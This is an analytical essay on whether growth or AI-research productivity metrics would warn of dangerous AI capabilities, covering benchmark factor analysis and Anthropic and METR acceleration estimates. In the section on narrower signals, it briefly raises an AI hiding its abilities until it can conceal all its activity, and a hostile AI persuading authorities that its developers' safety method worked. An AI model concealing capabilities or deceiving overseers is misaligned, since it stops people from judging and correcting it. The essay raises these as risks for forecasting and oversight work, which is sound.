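Cost is another reason AI might give people power before it speeds up economic growth. New AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and the price falls as chips and algorithms improve. AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace many of them, but Kokotajlo points out that one very clever system costing a million dollars a day could still be worth having to direct a political faction from behind the scenes. That is $365 million a year, which a government or a large company could afford.

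He also imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Its price would have to fall by a factor of 200 to compete with a worker who costs $50 an hour, which would take nearly eight years if the price halved every year. But the system could plan a campaign or advise a general from the first day, so its military use could come before any visible effect on ordinary work. This argument is weaker if a slightly less able predecessor is already cheap, as Christiano would expect.

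Secrecy, like cost, can keep useful AI out of the wider economy. In Kokotajlo's scenario of hoarded technology, rival superpowers keep most of the world's best AI research to themselves during a kind of cold war. Their systems could speed up growth, but nobody outside can buy them. Christiano's argument from profits depends on the builder wanting to sell, and a government that wants an advantage over its rivals might gladly give up the revenue.

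Private companies could make a similar choice without any secrecy agreement. Davidson suggests that a laboratory might prefer to use its best models and computing power to build the next model if this let it pull ahead. He still expects some sales to continue, because laboratories need money and other firms may specialise in serving customers.

### What the European conquests show

Kokotajlo offers a historical precedent for the balance of power shifting before economic growth accelerates. By 1700, European states directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its long-standing trend. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Someone relying on world output for warning of this shift in power would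 have noticed it a century or more too late.

In the discussion under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a commenter objected that growth was already remarkable by 1700. Lacking reliable output figures, the commenter mostly used population:

| Period | United Kingdom, growth per year | World, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
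| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Growth of 0.14% a year doubles a population in about 500 years. Sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, but common estimates are nearer 50 times. Kokotajlo replied that he had chosen 1700 because growth first looked unusual then, and that Europe's dominance was already secure by that date. He conceded that the precedent was weaker evidence than he had thought for a wide gap between growth and the point of no return.

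The same figures can be used for a rough version of Christiano's test. AI Impacts generalised it by asking whether an economy that doubles in $n$ years has always completed an earlier doubling in $4n$ years or less. World population was about 265 million in the year 1000, 425 million in 1500, 610 million in 1700 and 1 billion in 1820. Interpolating between those dates gives one doubling in about 620 years and the next in about 210. The first took about three times as long as the second, which is within the limit of four, so population growth counts as gradual by this standard. Europeans still took most of the Americas before the faster doubling was half complete.

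The table also suggests that growth in the country where a change begins is a better indicator than world growth. Between 1500 and 1700, Britain's population was already growing almost as fast as the world's would in the following century, so an observer who followed Britain would have seen the change one period earlier than one who followed the world total. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, though he thought most of his objections still applied to it.

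### What a narrower signal repairs

Watching AI-relevant domains extends this idea to the industry where the change begins, and its main advantage is a shorter adoption lag. Davidson expects impact takeoff within AI research to track capability takeoff fairly closely, because AI research is less regulated and laboratories have strong reasons to use their own systems. In the earlier example, AI able to do useful work existed at the start of 2028 but took six years to affect the economy. If laboratories needed only six months to turn it into faster research, the signal would appear in mid-2028, two and a half years before the dangerous system existed.

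Narrowing the signal also answers most of Yudkowsky's objection about regulation, at least for software, because nobody needs a permit to let a model write training code. It helps much less for chip plants and construction sites, which still face long delays.

Measuring from an earlier milestone also gives more warning. Like Chan and colleagues, Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before most other work. He gives a 25% chance that less than a year will separate AI able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks from AI able to do all of them. He puts the chance at 10% for the corresponding step within AI research alone. These estimates assume that AGI arrives by 2100, and he warns that they are not robust.

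AI research probably also shares more skills with hacking than most jobs do, because AI research and hacking both rely heavily on programming. The premise of shared skills is therefore more plausible for AI research and cyberattack than for world output and cyberattack.

However, narrowing the indicator to AI research weakens the argument that useful AI will come first because there are many more ways to be useful than to be dangerous. Across the whole economy, some useful application will almost certainly come before any given dangerous one, but AI research is a single, demanding application. AI could become competent at hacking while still mediocre at research, in which case a shorter adoption lag wouldn't help.

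Productivity measurements can still miss some expensive systems. A laboratory can afford a million-dollar-a-day AI that a typical employer can't, so costly abilities should show up in research sooner than in the wider economy. But the AI's own cost counts as an input, so a system that doubled both a laboratory's spending and its output would leave measured productivity unchanged. At a laboratory already spending $10 million a day, a system that cost another $1 million a day and raised output by 50% would still raise productivity by about 36%. The official would therefore do better to ask for output and spending separately.

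Secrecy is a bigger problem for narrower signals. Governments publish growth statistics that combine the activity of millions of firms. Data on research productivity comes from a few laboratories that have reasons to hide it, and in a cold war it might be a state secret. The hoarding superpower in Kokotajlo's scenario would see its own research accelerate and could prepare, while everyone else saw nothing. Yudkowsky adds the possibility that the AI itself hides what it can do. A system that could conceal only 95% of its activity would have good reason to behave normally until it could conceal all of it.

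The narrower signal helps least with persuasion. In one of the disasters Kokotajlo lists, AI persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that societies can no longer deal with AI's risks. In another, a hostile AI only has to convince the authorities that its developers' safety method worked, which many respected people would already be saying. Neither requires AI to improve a training algorithm or design a chip, so either could happen in a year when research productivity was ordinary.

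## Whether productive and dangerous skills rise together across models

Researchers have put well over a hundred AI models through many of the same tests, so the premise of shared skills is the easiest of the three to check. If research and hacking depend on the same general ability, models that score well on research tests should also score well on hacking tests. If they depend on separate abilities, a laboratory could double its research output with a model that hacks no better than the last one.

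### Looking for one ability behind many scores

The usual method comes from intelligence testing. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, models take the place of the people sitting the test, and tasks take the place of the questions. Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a score). Here is an invented one:

| Model | Coding | Hacking | Persuasion |
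|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 45 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 45 |

Researchers rescale each test's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that every test counts equally. They then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model when the squares of the weights add up to 1. If this component explains most of the variance and gives every test a positive weight, a single general ability is a reasonable summary of the scores.

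In this table, coding and hacking have a correlation of 0.8, and persuasion has a correlation of 0 with both. The first component therefore gives coding and hacking equal weights of 0.71 and ignores persuasion. Its variance is 1.8, and the three columns together have a variance of 3, so

$$\text{share of variance} = \frac{1 + 0.8}{3} = 60\%$$

Persuasion accounts for another 33%, and the difference between coding and hacking for the last 7%.

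A large first component can therefore leave out a skill completely. Suppose the table had nine tests that all correlated at 0.8 with one another, plus the same persuasion test. The first component would explain 74% of the variance and still contain no information about persuasion.

Four models are also far too few, since random scores would often produce a first component this large. Researchers guard against this with parallel analysis, which compares the components with those from random tables of the same size. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that no component passed this test in a table of 18 models and five measures. Two of its safety scores correlated at −0.64 across seven models but at +0.02 across 18.

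### The general factor and "Claudiness"

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied the method to its own collection of scores. It kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. Graduate-level science questions had a weight of 0.30, fixing bugs in real software 0.23, and the hardest set of mathematics problems 0.19.

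*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a stronger result, with one factor explaining 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a less clear-cut result from a 2023 analysis of 29 models, which found separate but related factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

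Rank correlations support the same conclusion as Epoch's components. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

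The second component in Epoch's data was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of operating a computer and doing office work, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as typical of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

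Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in either world. Epoch treats "Claudiness" as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

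If productive and dangerous skills depend on the same underlying abilities, a model that doubles a laboratory's research pace should also be a better hacker, even if no one trained it to hack. The official would need to know what else the laboratory had been training the model to do if the link between these skills depends on training choices.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

New models rarely take old tests, so a complete table covering several years does not exist. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by estimating how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. If one model has taken only an easy test and another only a hard one, models that took both show how the two tests compare. The formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

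$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

The formula describes a model by its capability $C_m$ and a benchmark by its difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$, which measures how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that goes from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

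Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without assuming how capability depends on a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes are less useful for estimating capability. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index.

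*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, concedes that a single number cannot really capture a model's abilities and says it was chosen for simplicity. The index can't prove that a general ability exists, because its formula assumes one, but the errors in its predictions are informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the bug-fixing benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

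A more serious limitation for the official is that hardly any of the tests measure dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* acknowledges that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to add 34 of them to build a separate index for cyber skills. The general factor shows that coding, science and mathematics rise together, but other data are needed to determine whether hacking and persuasion rise with them.

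### Tests of dangerous knowledge and skill

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues provided some of the first evidence on whether productive and dangerous skills rise together across models. They tested whether benchmarks sold as measures of safety actually measured general capability, which would let a company present a more capable model as a safer one. They computed a capability score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, which explained 71% of the variance. They then correlated these scores with the models' rankings on each safety benchmark.

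One of these was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues rate models as safer when they know less of this material, so they report negative correlations. Reversing the sign gives rank correlations between hazardous knowledge and general capability of 0.88 in biology, 0.81 in chemistry and 0.86 in cybersecurity. Scores on graduate-level science questions, which are not usually considered a measure of an ability separate from general capability, had a correlation of 0.78.

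That is good evidence that hazardous knowledge rose with general capability in the models of 2024. It is weaker evidence about hacking skill, because a model can answer questions about software flaws without being able to break into anything. The models also ranged from tiny to fairly large, and almost any two knowledge tests would rank such a group in a similar order.

Later comparisons often mix what a model can do with what it agrees to do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. Half of that score measured ignorance of hazardous biology, and the other half how often the model refused harmful requests. A model that learns more of this biology automatically loses points, so the pattern is partly a product of the scoring. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that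 capability tests of the same concept consistently ranked models alike, while safety tests of the same concept did not.

Whether persuasion rises with general capability depends on the persuasion test. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests on the same 15 models, mostly with another AI model playing the person to be persuaded. It compared the results with a capability score that combined a knowledge test and an instruction-following test. Eight of the persuasion tests were reliable enough to analyse. The rank correlation with capability was 0.90 for arguing for an opinion, −0.04 for playing a con artist who asks for money, and −0.57 for arguing for a false claim.

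Refusals explain much of the negative result. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its answers. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only answers that supported the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% for all the models. The models' ranking on the test then matched their capability. This suggests that the stronger models had the skill and declined to use it. The comparison could overstate their skill, though, if they argued mainly for the claims easiest to defend.

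Agreement between the eight tests also came mostly from the weaker models. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines, and zero among the five frontier models, which are the ones the official worries about. Five models are too few to establish that persuasion no longer rises with general ability.

### Two ways to misread a correlation

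Two skills can be strongly correlated across models just because both improve over time. Suppose a laboratory releases one model a year for five years, and scores in both coding and persuasion rise by 10 points a year, with fluctuations of about 5 points around each trend that are unrelated between the two skills. The trend contributes a variance of 200 to each series and the fluctuations contribute 25, so the expected correlation is roughly 200/225, or 0.89. Yet knowing that coding beat its trend in a given year would not help predict whether persuasion did too.

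Epoch AI warns of this in its own data, since models released years apart will rank alike on almost any benchmark. A better test uses departures from trend. For a model $i$ released at time $t_i$, let its two scores be

$$x_i = a + b\,t_i + u_i, \qquad y_i = c + d\,t_i + v_i$$

Because a productivity surge is a departure from trend, the question is whether $u$ and $v$ rise together. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A new leading model that scored 20 points above the best of a year earlier would be about 6 points above trend, and the official would want to know whether its hacking score was above trend too.

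*Safetywashing* does not control for release date or model size in any of its correlations. Their high values support the claim that larger models tend to have more of both kinds of skill, but not the stronger claim that an unexpected jump in one comes with a jump in the other. Epoch AI's indices for separate fields can show one-off jumps, but they can't be used to compare long-run trends between fields because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as its general index.

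The second mistake is to infer from a correlation which skill comes first. Suppose coding and hacking both depend entirely on general ability, so that a coding test and a hacking test rank all models identically. If the coding test has a difficulty of 140 on Epoch's scale and the hacking test 154, and the best models improve by 14 points a year, they will reach 50% on hacking a year after they reach 50% on coding. If the difficulties are swapped, the models will reach 50% on hacking a year before coding, but the rank correlation will still be 1.

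The lead time therefore depends on the difference in difficulty, much as it depended on the ratio of the two time horizons in the earlier formula. That difference is hard to estimate, partly because a score of 50% on a hacking test doesn't correspond to any particular real attack. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on Epoch's scale, as they do for IQ. Fourteen points might be a small improvement in one part of the scale and a large one in another.

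### Why skills that are easy to check may improve faster

A common explanation for uneven progress is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This requires a huge number of scores that are quick to obtain and mostly correct. A computer can test a program in seconds, but finding out whether an argument changed someone's mind requires a person, takes minutes or weeks, and gives a noisy answer.

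Suppose checking one attempt costs a tenth of a cent for code and $2 for persuasion. A budget of $10,000 would buy ten million scored attempts at coding and 5,000 at persuasion. Coding should then improve faster than general ability alone would predict.

Hacking should share most of this advantage because its results are usually easy to check. For example, a developer can test whether a program crashed or whether the attacker retrieved a protected file. Hacking also uses many of the same skills as programming, so training on ordinary code should help even if a developer never trains a model to attack anything. The exception is stealth, because a developer can't cheaply test whether experienced human defenders would notice the model.

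A simple model makes the prediction explicit. Let $g$ be general ability and $k$ the extra skill that comes from training on computer tasks with automatic checks, and suppose that

$$\text{coding} = g + k, \qquad \text{hacking} = g + 0.8k, \qquad \text{persuasion} = g$$

If a new model gains 5 points of $g$, all three skills rise by 5. If it gains 5 points of $k$ instead, coding rises by 5, hacking rises by 4, and persuasion does not change. A large gain in coding therefore predicts better hacking in either case, but better persuasion only if the gain was general. The official could try to distinguish the two cases by checking whether the model also improved at tasks far from programming, such as understanding video.

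This explanation only partly fits the second component in Epoch's data. Answers to hard mathematics problems are also easy to check, yet the models that did best on computer tasks tended to do worse on these problems. Easy checking makes fast progress possible, but developers still choose which skills to focus on.

Persuasion may also become easier to check. Dementaviciute and colleagues used one test in which a model has to trick another AI model into saying a secret word, and software alone scores the attempt. A developer could train on millions of such conversations, although the model might learn tricks that work only on other AI models. Companies that can see whether a customer bought something after a chat already have a check that involves real people.

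## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

If AI's coding and hacking skills improve together, a surge in AI research is worth watching for, but officials need a way to detect one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics they could use, drawn from experiments on models, surveys of staff, records of daily work, and basic facts about a company such as its headcount and spending. By the paper's own account, many of these are lagging indicators, because they record automation that has already happened. Scores on tests of research skill could give earlier notice, but nobody can yet use them to make precise predictions about real research.

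The share of work that AI does can also be a poor guide to the speed of research. Under the strict speed-up formula given earlier, AI that does its part almost instantly makes research 10 times as fast if it takes over 90% of the original working time, 20 times as fast at 95%, and 100 times as fast at 99%. Going from 95% to 99% therefore makes research five times as fast, although the share of work automated rises by only four percentage points. In practice, one task that only people can do, such as setting the direction of research, might limit the overall pace until AI takes it over.

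Most of the detailed public figures come from Anthropic. The main sources are its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the automation index it published in September, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table is ordered from measures of activity at the top to measures of progress at the bottom.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
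|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1× (2024) | 8× (second quarter of 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Staff estimates of their output with AI, relative to working without it | About 4× (March 2026) | About 12× (autumn 2026) |
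| Pace at which its models improve | 1× (March 2024 to October 2025) | About 2× (October 2026) |

Engineers merge eight times as much code, but the models improve only about twice as fast.

### Code

Anthropic's 80% is the share of lines merged into its production codebase that the company can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. AI generates half of new code at Google, according to an Alphabet earnings call that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites. Google's figure covers new code across a company that makes a lot of other software, so it doesn't show that Google has automated less of its AI research.

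A share of code also can't exceed 100%. Once it passes 80% it has little room left to register a further acceleration.

Code per engineer has no such ceiling. At Anthropic, it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own. But Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

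When code is easier to produce, people also take on less valuable work. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have happened. The errors were worth fixing once Claude could do it, but apparently not worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting the fixes as four years of output is misleading.

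Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also find that AI increased activity more than finished products, raising coding activity by as much as 180% and software releases by 30%. With those increases, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before.

One explanation is that other steps have not kept up. At Anthropic, human review of code has become a bottleneck. The company now has Claude review every proposed change before it is merged, and a retrospective test suggested that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. If automated review keeps improving, Anthropic could produce more finished software even if the share of code that Claude writes, the most widely quoted of these measures, stays the same.

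### Tasks that AI leads

The 26% comes from an index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5.

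Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in its internal documents and messages from July 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted the tasks into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people at the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

Using Claude to grade Claude's contribution is a weakness of the index. If the grader always overrates that contribution by the same amount, the index is too high but the trend may still be informative. If newer graders overrate it more than older ones did, the trend is unreliable too.

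The boundary between levels can also make steady improvement look like a surge. Suppose a task counts as AI-led once AI does more than half of it, and AI's share of every task rises from 45% in February to 55% in August. The index would go from 0% to 100%. The real index combines many different tasks, which should soften this effect, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months doesn't mean that AI became 26 times as useful.

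Despite these problems, this index may interest the official more than any count of code. An AI system that can complete most of a research task from a brief instruction has an ability that an autonomous attacker would also need.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), saying that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI's claim therefore describes which tasks the system can do with help, but doesn't include a figure for how much faster the company's research now goes.

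Some of the metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* need only a company's existing accounting records. One is the share of research spending that goes on computing power, which should rise as AI replaces human labour but can also rise for other reasons. A laboratory that spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else has a share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget for one large training run, the share rises to 89% even if AI does none of the research.

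A more specific measure is how much computing power a company uses to run AI for its own staff, compared with how much it uses to serve customers. If both double, the company has probably just grown, but if only internal use rises, automation is a better explanation. Headcount is harder to interpret because researchers may become more valuable until AI can do their whole job, so a laboratory could keep hiring them until shortly before it stopped needing them.

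### Fixed tests of research skill

A company's use of AI can rise because habits change, even if the models stay the same. A fixed test avoids this problem. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

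Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so a factor of 52 doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative and shows a very large improvement at reaching a goal someone else set.

Choosing the goal is a separate skill, and Anthropic tried to test part of it. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher took a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

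These figures overstate how well the models compare with people, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the person's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's day contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment, Mythos Preview would make the better choice about 42% of the time. A laboratory that let the model make every decision would probably make worse choices, although it might make them much faster.

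AI agents have also run a whole research project. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power.

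The result is impressive, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. It is strong evidence that AI can search for a solution when a score is available. It provides less evidence about whether AI can find problems worth solving, which may be what limits research once everything else takes little effort.

### What researchers say about their own output

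The simplest way to estimate how much AI raises researchers' productivity is to ask them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on even without AI, which excludes tasks like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

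The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by the autumn, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity, on average, at around 12 times what it would be without AI. That is triple the March median, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the newer one comes from informal polls and interviews.

People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed developers by 19%, but they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The follow-up trial probably understates the benefit of AI, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it and withheld the tasks where it helped most.

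Anthropic has nevertheless relied on surveys for important safety judgments. Its February 2026 conclusion about the risks of automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had become too capable for the available tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could have affected the answers. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it can replace researchers.

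Even an accurate survey would not measure how fast AI improves. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* distinguishes gains in research labour from gains in overall progress, because progress also depends on how much computing power limits the work. Completing four times as many research tasks could bring much less than four times the progress if researchers have to wait for chips.

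A standard formula from economics gives a sense of the difference. Let $u$ be the factor by which AI multiplies research labour, and let $a$, between 0 and 1, measure how much progress depends on labour and not on computing power. If computing power grows as before, then

$$\text{speed-up in progress} = u^{a}$$

| Gain in research labour | Progress if $a = 0.3$ | Progress if $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
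| 4× | 1.5× | 2.0× |
| 12× | 2.1× | 3.5× |

If $a$ is 0.3, even a twelvefold gain in labour only about doubles the pace. The staff estimates and the much lower estimate of overall progress are therefore compatible. If surveyed researchers report a fourfold gain, an official can't tell whether progress is 50% faster or twice as fast without knowing $a$, and economists disagree about its value.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used this kind of reasoning to ask whether more productive researchers could explain the unusually large improvement in Mythos Preview, and concluded that the productivity gain was probably too small. If he is right, the jump came mostly from something else and was not proof of automated research. Tom's Hardware made a related criticism of Anthropic's June essay, which doesn't separate AI's own contribution to recent progress from the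 contributions of computing power, data and human research.

### Whether progress has doubled

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* quotes the threshold as AI that compresses "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling of this pace that it could attribute to AI, and reported that it had not found one.

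METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and a large amount of unpublished data, so its disagreement with Anthropic about the threshold was not simply due to a lack of access.

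The most direct evidence is METR's wider assessment, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent more than eleven weeks working at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

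METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this estimate, the interviews and other data, METR judges that models are improving about twice as fast at well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

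Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was and weaken the case for a surge. Another possibility METR raises is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

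The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could still see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks the unreleased models make that reading untenable. He adds that a previous estimate in one of Anthropic's model reports was about 1.7, and that the newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

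Even a real doubling could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from faster growth in its training computing power. It guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but stresses how uncertain this is. It also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

These figures leave the doubling test undecided. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate. AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, short of a doubling. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the confidence interval and 2.4 at the top.

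The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the threshold in Anthropic's policy refers to 2018 to 2024. If progress was already 30% faster in METR's baseline period than in the earlier one, a 1.9-fold acceleration over METR's baseline is about 2.5-fold over the threshold's. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. A company that wants its thresholds to trigger action should specify the baseline, the index and the method of attribution before the data arrive.

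Outsiders can check little of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving other companies a roadmap for going faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

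The official may find the delay most discouraging. METR's estimate of the acceleration runs from October 2025, but she could not have read it until November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic could shorten the delay by publishing scores for its internal models as it obtains them. The rest of the delay comes from noise in the data. If scores normally rise by 14 points a year, doubling that rate adds only 3.5 extra points in the first three months, and a single model can easily be that far above the trend by chance.

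### When the signal is also a cause

Faster AI research also causes dangerous capabilities to arrive sooner, and each better model can speed up research on the next one. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that the possibility of a major strategic surprise from this feedback loop justifies preparing now.

AI adds to the research effort, but research also becomes harder as people use up the easy ideas. The loop speeds up if the first effect outweighs the second, and Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) study the condition for this. A much simplified version of their condition uses the official's original measure, the time a laboratory takes to halve the computing power it needs for a model of given quality. Halving that computing power doubles software efficiency.

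Suppose that each doubling requires $d$ times as much research effort as the one before, and that each doubling multiplies the effort available per month by $m$, because better AI does more of the work. Treating effort as constant within each doubling,

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{d}{m}$$

If $m$ is larger than $d$, each doubling takes less time than the last, even without additional people or chips. If $m$ is smaller, each doubling takes longer unless the laboratory adds outside resources.

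Suppose $d$ is 1.5 and the last doubling took 12 months. If the better AI from each doubling raises research effort by only 20%, the next doubling takes 15 months and the one after that nearly 19. If it raises effort by 100%, the next two take 9 months and nearly 7.

Researchers disagree mainly about $m$. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Eth and Davidson explore whether software progress alone could keep accelerating, while Erdil and Barnett argue that automating AI research alone probably won't accelerate AI progress. The availability of chips for experiments is an important part of this dispute.

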